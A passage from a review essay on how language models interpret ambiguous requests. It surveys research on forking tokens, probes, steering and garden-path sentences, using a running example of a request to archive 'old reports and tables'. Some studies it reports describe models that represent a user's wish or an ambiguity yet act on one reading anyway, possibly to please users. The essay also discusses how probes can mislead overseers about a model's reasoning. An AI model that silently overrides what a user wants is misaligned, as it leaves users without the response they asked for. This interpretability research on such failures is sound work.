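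*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) builds on this by examining how the network combines the tasks. It studies task vectors, which are directions in the activations that represent tasks, and compares a transformer's predictions with those of an ideal system that identifies the most likely task and then acts as if it were certain. The transformer instead blended the tasks within a single prediction. Its predictions varied continuously with the tasks' relative weights, and steering between task vectors shifted them gradually. But these tasks came from the transformer's training, and Xiong and colleagues' prompts contain many explicit examples of each task. The archive request contains only a phrase that can be grouped in two ways, and a model might treat it differently.

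### Resampling from inside an answer

When a model writes out its reasoning first, it may settle on a reading somewhere along the way. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method for finding where. They generate one response, then go back to each token in it and list the alternatives that had a probability of at least 5%. They insert each alternative in turn, let the model finish the text 30 times, and record the final answers. Weighting these by the probability of each token gives the outcome distribution at position t:

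o_t = Σ p(w | text before t) · o_t,w

Here w is a possible next token and o_t,w is the distribution of final answers after the model writes it.

Suppose a model handling the archive request has written "The user wants me to archive the old reports and", and the next word is "all" with probability 0.6 or "old" with probability 0.4. If it archives sales-table-2026 in 95% of continuations after "all" and 5% after "old", the probability of archiving it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 before the next word and 0.95 once the model has written "all". A word whose replacement would change the outcome this much is called a forking token. A model that commits to a reading as it writes should produce such tokens.

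Bigelow and colleagues found many forking tokens in GPT-3.5's answers. In one question, the model had to identify an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara instead. From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Some forks were more surprising, such as one in an arithmetic problem where the answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero for a coin-flipping puzzle to 63% for joining the last letters of names.

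*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example closer to a choice between readings. A model had to decide whether two accounting values meant the same thing. Whether it wrote "transferred" or "financial" determined how it interpreted the first item, and later word choices determined which year it assigned to the second value and its final verdict.

An apparent fork may just be sampling error. If half of all continuations lead to "yes", an estimate from 30 of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so neighbouring positions can easily differ by 10 points or more by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 continuations per alternative token for two multiple-choice questions. Most of the apparent jumps disappeared, leaving smooth stretches separated by a few sharp forks. The error shrank with the square root of the number of samples, so halving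 it takes four times as many samples.

Because of this, the original version of the method used about a million tokens to analyse one response. *Forking Fast* uses about an eighth as many, with a small loss of accuracy, by first detecting forks and then pooling samples from neighbouring positions between them. At the largest forks, pooling did slightly worse than the raw data. The tests covered only two models, each with 8 billion parameters, and only multiple-choice questions.

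### When the outcome is settled

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined resampling with steering in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* to study points where a model's answer can go more than one way. In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3% profit. Llama-3.2 3B found the cost correctly but then wrote "loss" at token 114. The correct answer was still possible until that word, after which almost every continuation ended with a 3% loss.

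The researchers then tried to steer the model back to the correct answer. They got the steering direction by comparing 500 responses that reached that answer with 500 that didn't. Steering often worked when it started before token 114, but hardly ever after that. Across token positions, steering success correlated moderately (0.57) with the probability that the model would have reached the correct answer without steering.

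After token 114, the word "loss" was in the text and could influence every later step. The steering may have failed because it couldn't outweigh that word, so the failure doesn't establish that the model had already settled on a reading internally. For the archive request, an overseer who wanted to change the model's reading would probably do better to delete the word "all" and everything after it than to steer the model from that point on.

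Zur and colleagues also tested whether hidden states, the activations at each token, predict the outcome distribution. They trained probes on ten problems and measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, while a probe on Llama's activations gave 0.11. A probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, which was given only Llama's text, gave 0.19, so most of the predictive information was available from the text.

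The remaining difference may reflect information that Llama had not yet written, or Gemma may represent the text less usefully. The researchers trained and tested the probes on different tokens of the same response, where neighbouring tokens tend to have similar outcomes. This would have made prediction easier for both probes, so the gap between them is more informative than either probe's score.

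A model can also settle on an answer before stating it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-4B on questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, requiring the model to write several lines before its verdict. At each token, the researchers computed the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They counted the model as committed from the first token at which it gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 88%, provided that it didn't switch sides before stating that answer. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, which was about 37 to 54 tokens into the response. The lead was shorter in a stricter replication.

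The model settled early on the answer it went on to give, whether or not that answer was correct. In one set of questions, eight wrong responses were also settled early. Steering changed the log-odds slightly but rarely changed the final answer. The tests used short, rigid templates, and the model always wrote its most likely next token, so how early the answer is settled may differ in ordinary reasoning.

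How early a model settles on an answer also seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at various points and made the models answer immediately. They compared these forced answers with the predictions of probes and of a separate model that read only the reasoning so far. On general-knowledge questions, the forced answers and the probes matched the final answer long before the separate model could predict it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, although a moderate gap remained for GPT-OSS.

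If easy requests work the same way, a model might decide what to do with the archive folder before writing a word. Resampling would then find no fork, because every continuation would lead to the same action. A forced early answer would show that action, but not that the model had settled on a reading, since it can decide to archive sales-table-2021 without settling on one.

In another experiment, *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) restarted a distilled reasoning model's answers at the 25th or the 200th token. Accuracy fell in both cases, and fell further at the later point. The paper attributes this to the model being locked into its path, which would suggest that commitment deepens as a model writes. But if the original answers were ordinary random samples, new endings drawn in the same way should be correct just as often on average. The drop may therefore come from some other difference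 between the original and restarted answers.

### Ambiguous for one model but not for another

All these methods test for readings that a researcher already has in mind, but some of those readings may be unavailable to a particular model. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about only the 2016 film has just one answer to give, so its confident reply is not evidence of how it handles ambiguity.

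Tang and colleagues distinguish a question's world ambiguity, the number of correct answers it allows, from its model ambiguity, the number a given model can reach. Their method for estimating model ambiguity, CircleClar, needs only the model's outputs. It prompts the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer would be correct, then answers the rewritten question several times. If the model reliably gives the same answer, CircleClar counts it as one the model can reach. An invented answer, such as a third voice actor, would often fail this test.

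The researchers tried this with four models on factual questions and requests for database queries. CircleClar recovered the set of reachable answers best in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the largest set of questions, it scored 49.3 out of 100 with GPT-5.5, compared with 44.8 for simply sampling 50 answers. The checking step helped small models most, since they made up more answers. Larger models could reach more of the correct answers, but even the largest fell well short of the full set. Several existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a question was ambiguous for a given model.

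If a model archives sales-table-2026 every time, an overseer can't tell from the outputs alone whether it considered the wide reading and rejected it or never found it. Asking the model to list the request's possible meanings would help distinguish these cases, but the list would only show what the model can find when prompted. The model may not have looked for other meanings while carrying out the request.

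CircleClar also treats two interpretations as the same if they lead to the same answer. This makes sense for deciding whether the model should ask the user a question, because the user's reply wouldn't change the answer. But the rule merges the two readings of the archive request whenever the file is sales-table-2021.

### What frequencies leave out

Sampling shows how often a model gives each answer, but even a very precise frequency may not reveal what the model represented in any one run. If a model archives sales-table-2026 in all 300 runs, the probability that it would leave the file alone is probably below 1%. The wide reading could still have been present in its activations every time, even though the narrow one determined what it did. If the model archives the file in only some runs, resampling can help to show whether it blends the two readings or commits to one in each run, but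 only if it chooses between them in its written reasoning.

The same problem affects attempts to explain a single action after the fact. Suppose an investigator reruns a model from just before it did something harmful, and it does the same thing in 40% of continuations. If editing a sentence lowered that figure to 5%, the investigator would know that the sentence affects how likely the action is, but not which reading of it led to the action in the original run. The edit might have removed that reading or made the action less likely for another reason.

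Edited prompts work best when the readings call for different actions. Replacing sales-table-2021 with sales-table-2026 separates the wide and narrow readings, just as reversing the payoffs separated a fixed habit from a choice that followed the incentive. However, the result applies to the new prompt, and a recent date in the file name could influence how the model understands "old". For the original request about sales-table-2021, the model would answer "yes" under either reading, so repeated answers would not show which reading it used.

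## What probes find when a request is ambiguous

Researchers have trained probes to detect that a request is ambiguous and, less often, to detect which reading of it a model has represented. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. A model might represent that phrases like "old reports and tables" are often unclear without representing either grouping, or it might represent both groupings without any general signal for ambiguity. An overseer could use a reliable ambiguity signal to decide when a model should stop and ask, but it wouldn't show what the model was about to do with the current tables.

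### Questions with a missing detail

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, paired questions that lack a detail with versions that supply it. For example, they paired "Who was the president in 1989?" with a version that named Russia. The shorter question is, strictly speaking, underspecified rather than ambiguous. The researchers ran such questions through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each question, and trained probes on 400 questions of each kind to tell the two kinds apart. On 1,000 new questions of each kind, the probes classified 90.65% to 97.10% correctly.

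Each activation vector in these models contains thousands of numbers, which the paper calls neurons, and the signal was concentrated in very few of them. Adding random noise to one neuron in Mistral or Gemma, or to three in Llama, sharply reduced the probe's accuracy. The same neurons stood out in both datasets, and a probe that used only these was almost as accurate as one that used the whole vector. In Gemma, the one-neuron probe passed 90% accuracy by the second layer.

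A signal this simple and this early may reflect the length of the question more than its ambiguity. The clear version of a question is usually longer because it contains the missing detail, and averaging over tokens can let a probe detect that difference. Some transformers have a few coordinates with an enormous value at the first token and small values everywhere else. If such a coordinate is 300 at the first token and close to zero afterwards, its average is about 30 for a question of 10 tokens and 25 for one of 12. A probe could then separate short questions from long ones using that coordinate alone, in any dataset. Testing the probes on clear and ambiguous questions of equal length would show whether they rely on length.

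Zhang and colleagues also steered the models on ambiguous questions that the models had always answered directly. Changing only the selected neurons made the models abstain, either by asking for clarification or by declining to answer, in 11.6% to 52.0% of cases. Changing the whole vector raised this to 53.6% to 93.2%. But the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions on which a model had abstained with clear questions that it had answered, so the direction may represent abstaining for any reason. The results show that steering can make the models abstain, but not that they normally abstain because they represent the question as ambiguous.

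### Asking the model and probing it

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared probes with direct questions. In one of their sentences, "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person may have the telescope. They replaced "telescope" with "binoculars", which keeps both readings, or with "dress", which leaves only one plausible. They then asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether such sentences were ambiguous. On the structural ambiguities, accuracy ranged from 0.36 for Mistral to 0.53 for Gemma, which answered "yes" to almost everything. Probes on Llama-3's and Gemma's activations at the last noun and the final punctuation mark were right at least 90% of the time.

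The researchers trained and tested these probes on only 142 variants of the telescope sentence, so the results don't establish that the models detect the ambiguity but fail to report it. A probe could succeed on these variants by learning which nouns name something to look through, which wouldn't help it with "old reports and tables".

The probes also scored 0.6 to 0.7 at the first noun and the first verb. At those words, the model hasn't yet read the last noun, which decides whether a second reading is plausible in sentences like these. The scores must therefore come from something else, such as unequal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences or other differences in wording. They are a better baseline for the 0.9 score than a coin flip.

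The models also had a harder task because, unlike the probes, they weren't shown labelled examples of what the researchers counted as ambiguous. The sentence about the dress has the same two grammatical structures as the one about the telescope, so a model has some reason to call it ambiguous. Karamolegkou and colleagues are also cautious because many of the original sentences are available online, and they suspect that the models partly rely on memorised patterns.

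Unequal training complicates other comparisons too. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation, and whether it calls for an action that changes something. On 920 test requests, the probes for four models got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The models did substantially worse when they had to classify the same requests in words, but they had seen only four examples, while the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests.

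*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can detect ambiguity to some extent when prompted to analyse a question, but rarely show it when they simply have to answer.

### Ambiguous building instructions

The examples so far are questions and isolated sentences, where a wrong interpretation produces at worst a wrong answer. In *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析* (貝出 and 井之上, 2026), Naohiro Kaide and Naoya Inoue studied how agents represent ambiguous instructions, using a task in which a model places coloured blocks on a grid. In their opening illustration, a user asks for a green block on top when there are two places it could go, and the model just puts it in one of them.

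The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and two Gemma-3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance by macro F1, which averages the scores for clear and ambiguous instructions, giving both kinds equal weight. Only 72 of the 697 test instructions were ambiguous. A program that treated every instruction as clear would be right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47.

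When the prompt didn't mention that instructions might be ambiguous, the models' responses scored between 0.48 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. After the researchers added this hint, some worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, the responses scored 0.51 to 0.62, and probes on the activations scored 0.58 to 0.63. The probe clearly outscored the responses in the smallest Qwen model (0.606 against 0.511), but the two were almost equal in the largest (0.625 against 0.624). The probe scores also come from the best layer and token position for each model, which favours the probes. Earlier researchers had reached 0.73 and 0.82 by training language models specifically to detect such ambiguity, so the probes probably missed much of the available evidence.

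When the prompt had neither the hint nor worked examples, step-by-step reasoning more than doubled Qwen3-14B's success rate at building from clear instructions, from 0.237 to 0.514, but the probe's score for detecting ambiguity fell slightly, from 0.651 to 0.608. The probes did best in the middle and later layers, and their scores dropped in the final layer. Park and Kim (2025), in *Where do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?*, likewise detected ambiguous prompts better from an intermediate layer than from the last.

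Kaide and Inoue suggest that a model may represent an ambiguity and carry out one interpretation anyway, perhaps because training has taught it to please the user. Their results are averages, so they don't show whether this happened for any particular instruction. A probe with a macro F1 of 0.62 makes many mistakes, so a high score on the green-block request would be weak evidence that the model had represented the ambiguity before acting. Kaide and Inoue acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the probes may have used shortcuts.

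### Controls for a probe

Researchers use several controls to check what a probe has learned, and each catches a different mistake. One is to shuffle the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that randomly reassigns the training labels but leaves the activations and test labels unchanged. A probe trained this way should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the real probe's high score may come from unbalanced labels or a flaw in the procedure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control probes for one two-way task scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

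Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound like question length. Length correlates with the real labels but not the shuffled ones, so a probe that only measured length would pass this control.

The random labels of a control task are stricter than a shuffle in one respect. Each word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so a probe can score well by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual measure, called selectivity:

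selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 0.95 on the real labels has a selectivity of 0.35 if it scores 0.60 on the random ones, but only 0.02 if it scores 0.93 on them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that such control tasks are unsuitable where a probe couldn't succeed by memorising words, as in its experiments on counting characters.

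Testing on new wordings guards against memorisation more directly. For the archive request, a researcher could train a probe on requests that use "old" and test it on requests that use "outdated" or "expired". The researcher could also train a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the words of the request but not the model's activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model interpreted the request.

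Choo and colleagues made this comparison tougher by writing 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One asks about a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests that the model needs to check a live inventory, but the question supplies the number. On these requests, the probes beat the best text-only baseline by about 20 to 24 percentage points. A similar version of the archive request might be "archive the old reports and the tables, however old", where "old" appears near "tables" but all the tables should be archived.

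A probe can also miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that most probes can only find information that lies along a direction, and that a more flexible probe sometimes recovers grammatical structure better. But the more flexible a probe is, the more its results may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. For example, if the vectors only identify the words in the request, a powerful enough probe could learn to group those words even if the model never did.

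### Whether there is a second reading to find

A model may contain an ambiguity signal even when it has only one reading available. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity in LLMs is a concept missing problem*, argue that this is common. One of their examples, "Show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots", has the same structure as the archive request. They asked Llama-3.3-70B for two interpretations, and both sentences it gave meant that the pilots should speak Spanish too. When they put a placeholder for a hidden word before "pilots", the model produced both readings.

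They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to see what had changed. One feature that appeared with the placeholder was described as "Start of new paragraph or point in explanatory text". When they removed the placeholder and strongly activated this feature instead, the model again gave both readings. They also sampled answers to 20 ambiguous questions and found almost no variation in meaning until they activated what they call the missing concepts. Activating random concepts also increased the variation, but by less.

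Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model lacked the second reading. But they measured what the model wrote, and a model could represent both readings and still give uniform answers. The intervention doesn't settle the question either, because the feature might have created the second reading by making the model treat "pilots" as a new item in a list. Probing for each reading separately before the intervention could help show whether the second was already there.

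Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found that probes decoded a text's correct category less well when the prompt left out the instructions or the list of categories.

There is some evidence about how models represent the different meanings of a single word. Regneri and colleagues trained small models on texts in which they had merged pairs of words. "Structalade" replaced half the occurrences of both "structure" and "marmalade", and "papango" did the same for "mango" and "papaya". The researchers then measured whether adding one of the original words to a sentence moved the model's activations towards that word's meaning. In the middle layers, it did for unrelated pairs such as "structalade". Without an added word, the activations leaned towards the more frequent original word.

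Words like "papango" didn't shift at all. Regneri and colleagues suggest that mango and papaya may be too similar for a shift to be visible, or that the model may leave the choice open when nothing depends on it. If the model does leave such choices open, a researcher may find that it hasn't settled an unstated detail, such as which folder to use as the archive.

### Recognition or criticism

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) goes beyond detecting ambiguity and tries to decode what a person wants. Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, is the study's only author. The main experiments use six open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

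In each message in the experiment, the sender shares a finished object and wants either recognition or criticism. A message might begin "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish". Both end with the same words, in which the sender presents the birdhouse and says it works now. Someone who read only the ending couldn't tell which response the sender wanted. Kwon wrote eight openings for each wish and combined them with 60 objects to make 120 messages.

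The probe uses the activations at the last position before the model's reply. Although the messages end identically, the probe could still detect words from the opening, because attention can carry traces of them forward. Kwon therefore trained each probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. With shuffled labels, it never exceeded 0.61. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a message contains, scored 0.48, slightly below chance. The probe also reached 1.00 in the other five models.

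When Kwon deliberately let the same wordings appear in training and testing, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer tested, as expected if it only had to recognise words. With new wordings, its accuracy rose with depth, which suggests that the model had done some computation on the message by the later layers.

The bag-of-words score makes the result look stronger than it is. A bag-of-words classifier can't connect "flaws" with "critique" unless both appeared in its training data, whereas a language model gives related words similar vectors. The probe might be detecting a blunt or proud tone. A sentence-embedding baseline like the one Choo and colleagues included would have been a harder test, because it also represents related wordings similarly.

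Kwon ran other tests that address part of this worry. In one, both kinds of message contained an explicit request, either to celebrate the object or to criticise it. The probe scored 0.90 to 1.00 in four models, compared with 0.69 for bag-of-words. In another, the sender never stated a preference but mentioned that the object was a birthday present for a parent or was going into a portfolio, and the probe scored 0.87 to 0.95, compared with 0.65 for bag-of-words.

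A birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon also trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 0.83 in Qwen-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-8B. Much of what the probe learned from the warm messages didn't carry over, at least in Llama.

These results support the claim that probes can decode the sender's wish. They don't show that a model holds two readings of one message, because each message's opening or context points to one wish. To test for competing readings, a researcher could leave out the opening and apply a separate probe for each wish to the same run.

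### A wish that the reply doesn't follow

Kwon then checked whether the models' replies respected the wish for recognition. A reply failed if it offered feedback that nobody had asked for, such as a promise of guidance. Kwon used a list of phrases to score the replies, and three human raters, one of them the author, largely agreed with it on a sample of 60. The table gives the share of recognition messages that each model handled as the sender wanted, first by default and then with steering towards recognition:

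| Model | Default | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Only the first three models have a large gap between what the probe can decode and what the reply does. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B are small too. An explicit instruction about the sender's wish raised Qwen-3B's score to 0.93, nearly as high as steering did, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45.

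Something in the opening affects the reply, since Qwen-3B offered feedback in 35% of its replies to people who wanted recognition, while people who wanted criticism got it 63% to 80% of the time across the models. Kwon calls the wish "discarded" in these models, meaning that the default reply doesn't act on it, but that is too strong a description of the whole pattern. A general habit of offering help could be outweighing the sender's wish in about a third of cases, as the narrow reading outweighed the wide one for sales-table-2026. The wish would then influence every reply, including those where it was outweighed.

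The gap also differs from the loophole cases, where a model can identify the intended meaning but picks another that suits its instructions. Kwon's prompts do not reward a model for offering feedback.

### What steering does and doesn't show

Kwon first tried steering with the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of message at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. But adding this direction tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then took the direction from the probe's weights instead and searched for a layer where steering worked, which was layer 30 in Qwen-3B.

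According to Kwon, the experiments don't isolate which change mattered. A later sweep across layers appears to use directions from the probe's weights throughout. Steering at layer 24 still raised the score only from 0.65 to 0.67, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 1.00, so the move to a later layer was probably necessary. The probe could read the wish perfectly at layer 24, but steering along its direction there barely changed the reply.

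One possible explanation is that the model represents the wish early and uses it late. Kwon points out that the same delay might occur with any feature, including ones that a model acts on, so the delay isn't evidence that the model ignored the wish.

Searching for a layer also risks picking one that works by luck. For Qwen-3B and Llama-8B, Kwon chose the layer and strength using some of the objects and tested them on the rest. Steering still raised the score from 0.70 to 1.00 for Qwen-3B and from 0.53 to 0.87 for Llama-8B. For the other four models, Kwon used the same messages for the search and the test.

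Another check compares the learned direction with random ones. Across 24 messages, Qwen-3B offered feedback on 17 when Kwon steered it towards criticism and on 3 when Kwon steered it towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference from 48 random directions of the same length was 13. In Qwen-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16, and the largest random difference was 15. Strong steering in an arbitrary direction can evidently change these replies a great deal too. When Kwon allowed longer replies, Qwen-3B went back to offering feedback, and the learned direction's difference fell to 4, below the random maximum of 12.

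Steering seems to do more than restore the normal influence of the sender's wish. At full strength, the added vector is as long as the layer's average activation, and its effect is larger than that of the messages themselves. In the two smaller Qwen models, people who asked for criticism got it at rates of 0.77 and 0.80. Qwen-3B's rate for recognition messages is 0.35, which is 1.8 to 2.0 lower in log-odds. Steering reduces that rate to 0.02, a further drop of about 3.3. This calculation is rough because 0.02 represents a single reply out of 60.

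Shih and colleagues recommend testing whether a steering direction still works when it is no larger than the natural difference between matched prompts. They also test whether copying in the activation from the correct prompt is enough to redirect the computation. Kwon's pairs of messages would suit this copying test well because their endings are identical. A researcher could copy the activation at one late position from a recognition message into a criticism message, and vice versa.

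Kwon also considers whether the direction just suppresses feedback. Steering towards recognition made the two smaller Qwen models largely stop criticising even when the sender had asked them to be blunt, with feedback falling from 0.77 to 0.07 and from 0.80 to 0.12. This result fits both explanations, because a model would withhold criticism if it now took the sender to want recognition or if steering had just suppressed its feedback.

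Kwon's main argument against suppression is that the direction separating replies with feedback from replies without it is almost at right angles to the steering direction. But later layers can turn a push along one direction into a change along another, so the angle at one layer doesn't determine how steering affects the output. A better test would be a message that asks for recognition and also contains an unrelated question, such as which paint lasts longest outdoors. The steered model should still answer the paint question if steering changes how it understands the sender, but not if steering suppresses advice in general.

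Even if the direction does represent the sender's wish, the experiment doesn't show why Qwen-3B offered unwanted feedback. The model may have represented the wish without using it. It may have used the wish but had a stronger tendency to offer help. Or the later layers may have lacked the wish in a usable form until steering supplied it. In all three cases, strong enough steering towards recognition would produce the replies that Kwon observed.

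To find the cause of the original reply, a researcher would have to change something present in the original run, and could start by removing the representation of the wish from the activations. If Qwen-3B then offered feedback much more often, the representation had been suppressing feedback, so it would be wrong to say the model had discarded the wish. Kwon removed attention heads one at a time to look for the source of the unwanted feedback, but removing the best candidate improved only one of sixteen replies, and removing an early-layer head, included for comparison, did equally well.

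Another of Kwon's experiments shows that even when a probe can decode what the sender wants, there may be no direction that controls the reply. The sender described a difficulty and wanted either support or a solution. The probe scored 0.71 to 0.86 in the six models, against 0.57 for bag-of-words. Steering towards support reduced unwanted solutions, with differences of 6 and 11 in the two models tested, but random directions produced differences of up to 19 and 16. Kwon reports this as a null result.

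### Information that the model doesn't use

The standard objection to probing is that a probe may find information that doesn't affect what the model does. A model's activations contain many by-products of its training on text. For instance, probes could decode the sender's wish with 99% accuracy in versions of Qwen and Llama that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Tracking what speakers want helps a model predict how a conversation continues, but that doesn't determine what an assistant built from it will do with the information.

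*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes an early test for this by Elazar and colleagues. They used a probe to find the direction for a property, removed that direction from the model's activations, and measured how much worse the model became at its task. The test is informative only if the removal eliminates all information about the property and leaves unrelated information intact.

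*Decodability is Not Causality* applies a finer version of this test to a probe for truth. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B true and false statements and told it to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features changed 6% of answers when the features ranked highly only for the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random.

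Removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared features did. An overseer watching that score would think the model had reassessed the statement, although its answer usually stayed the same. The contrast was weaker in a stricter test, where the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. There, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Some of what the probe reads therefore seems to influence the model, even where the ranking suggests otherwise.

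The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent the category that a thing belongs to. In two Llama models, probes could decode the category, and changing the corresponding directions fairly strongly influenced the words the models predicted. In Qwen3 14B, the probes also often did reasonably well, but the same kind of change influenced predictions only weakly. A probe that identifies the reading behind one model's answer may therefore not do so in another model.

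Despite the objection, a decoded reading may still affect the answer when ablating it changes nothing, because a backup mechanism may have taken over or the probe's direction may have captured only part of the reading. If a probe detects the narrow reading in the run where the model archives sales-table-2026, that reading is a possible cause of the action, and intervening on it in the same run could test whether it is.

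## Interventions on sentences with two parses

Sentences with two possible parses (grammatical structures) are well suited to testing whether a reading drives an answer, because each parse requires a different next word.

### Garden path sentences

Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" assume the bill is what the politician signed. On that reading, a comma should come next. But the sentence could also continue "was ready to print", in which case "the bill" is the subject of a new clause and the sentence doesn't say what the politician signed. Linguists call this a garden path sentence because its opening leads readers to a parse that later words rule out. A comma after "signed" would prevent the mistake.

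Most of the experiments below use one or more of these three types:

| Opening | Misleading reading | Reading if "was" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | the politician signed the bill | the bill begins a new clause |
| The guitarist knew the song | the guitarist was familiar with the song | the guitarist knew something about the song |
| The woman brought the mail | the woman brought the mail | somebody brought the mail to the woman |

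In a garden path sentence, a later word determines the structure. The archive request contains nothing that does, so a model that has read "old reports and tables" has to act while both groupings are still possible.

### How many parses people hold

Psycholinguists have disagreed for decades about what readers do before a sentence's structure becomes clear. In serial theories, a reader builds one parse and revises it if it fails. In parallel theories, a reader keeps several parses with different weights, and a sentence is hard when its ending favours a parse that had little weight. Both kinds of theory predict that people slow down at "was", so researchers measure how much they slow down.

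*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 2,000 people read, one word at a time, sentences that temporarily allow two parses. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words than when "who was" came before "fed". Language models show a much weaker effect. A word's surprisal is the negative log of the probability the model gave it, and GPT-2's surprisal over these words was about 4 bits higher without "who was". In ordinary sentences, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so this increase predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

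One possible explanation is that language models hold more parses than people do, so the correct one is usually available. Timkey and colleagues tested this with a network that builds explicit parses, which let them limit how many it kept, from 1,000 down to 1. Keeping between 2 and 10 parses made the predicted delays longer, but they were still far too short. Even when the researchers removed every parse that fitted the correct reading, the surprisal at "remained" was too low to account for the human delay. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people take an extra step of reanalysis, which surprisal doesn't measure. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that suitably trained GPT-2 models can account for the human delays through surprisal.

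A small garden path effect is weak evidence that a language model represents both parses. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it does.

### Finding the features behind a continuation

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, intervened on two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They used 72 garden path sentences, 24 of each of three types, cut off before the structure became clear. They also wrote unambiguous versions by changing the verb. For example, "After the politician rejected the bill" allows only the misleading reading, because "rejected" needs an object, while "After the politician arrived the bill" allows only the other reading.

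The researchers measured a model's preference as the probability of a token that fits the misleading reading minus the probability of "was". That token was a comma for the "signed" sentences and a full stop for the others. Both models preferred the misleading reading of the "signed" sentences and the other reading of the "knew" sentences. Neither token was likely in the "brought" sentences, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

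To find what produced these preferences, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert an activation vector x into a long list of features f, then rebuild an approximation x̂ from them:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The matrices W and the vectors b come from training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training penalises active features, so only a few of the thousands of features are above zero at any token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

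Hanna and Mueller scored each feature by how much the model's preference would change if they set that feature to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect as

effect ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

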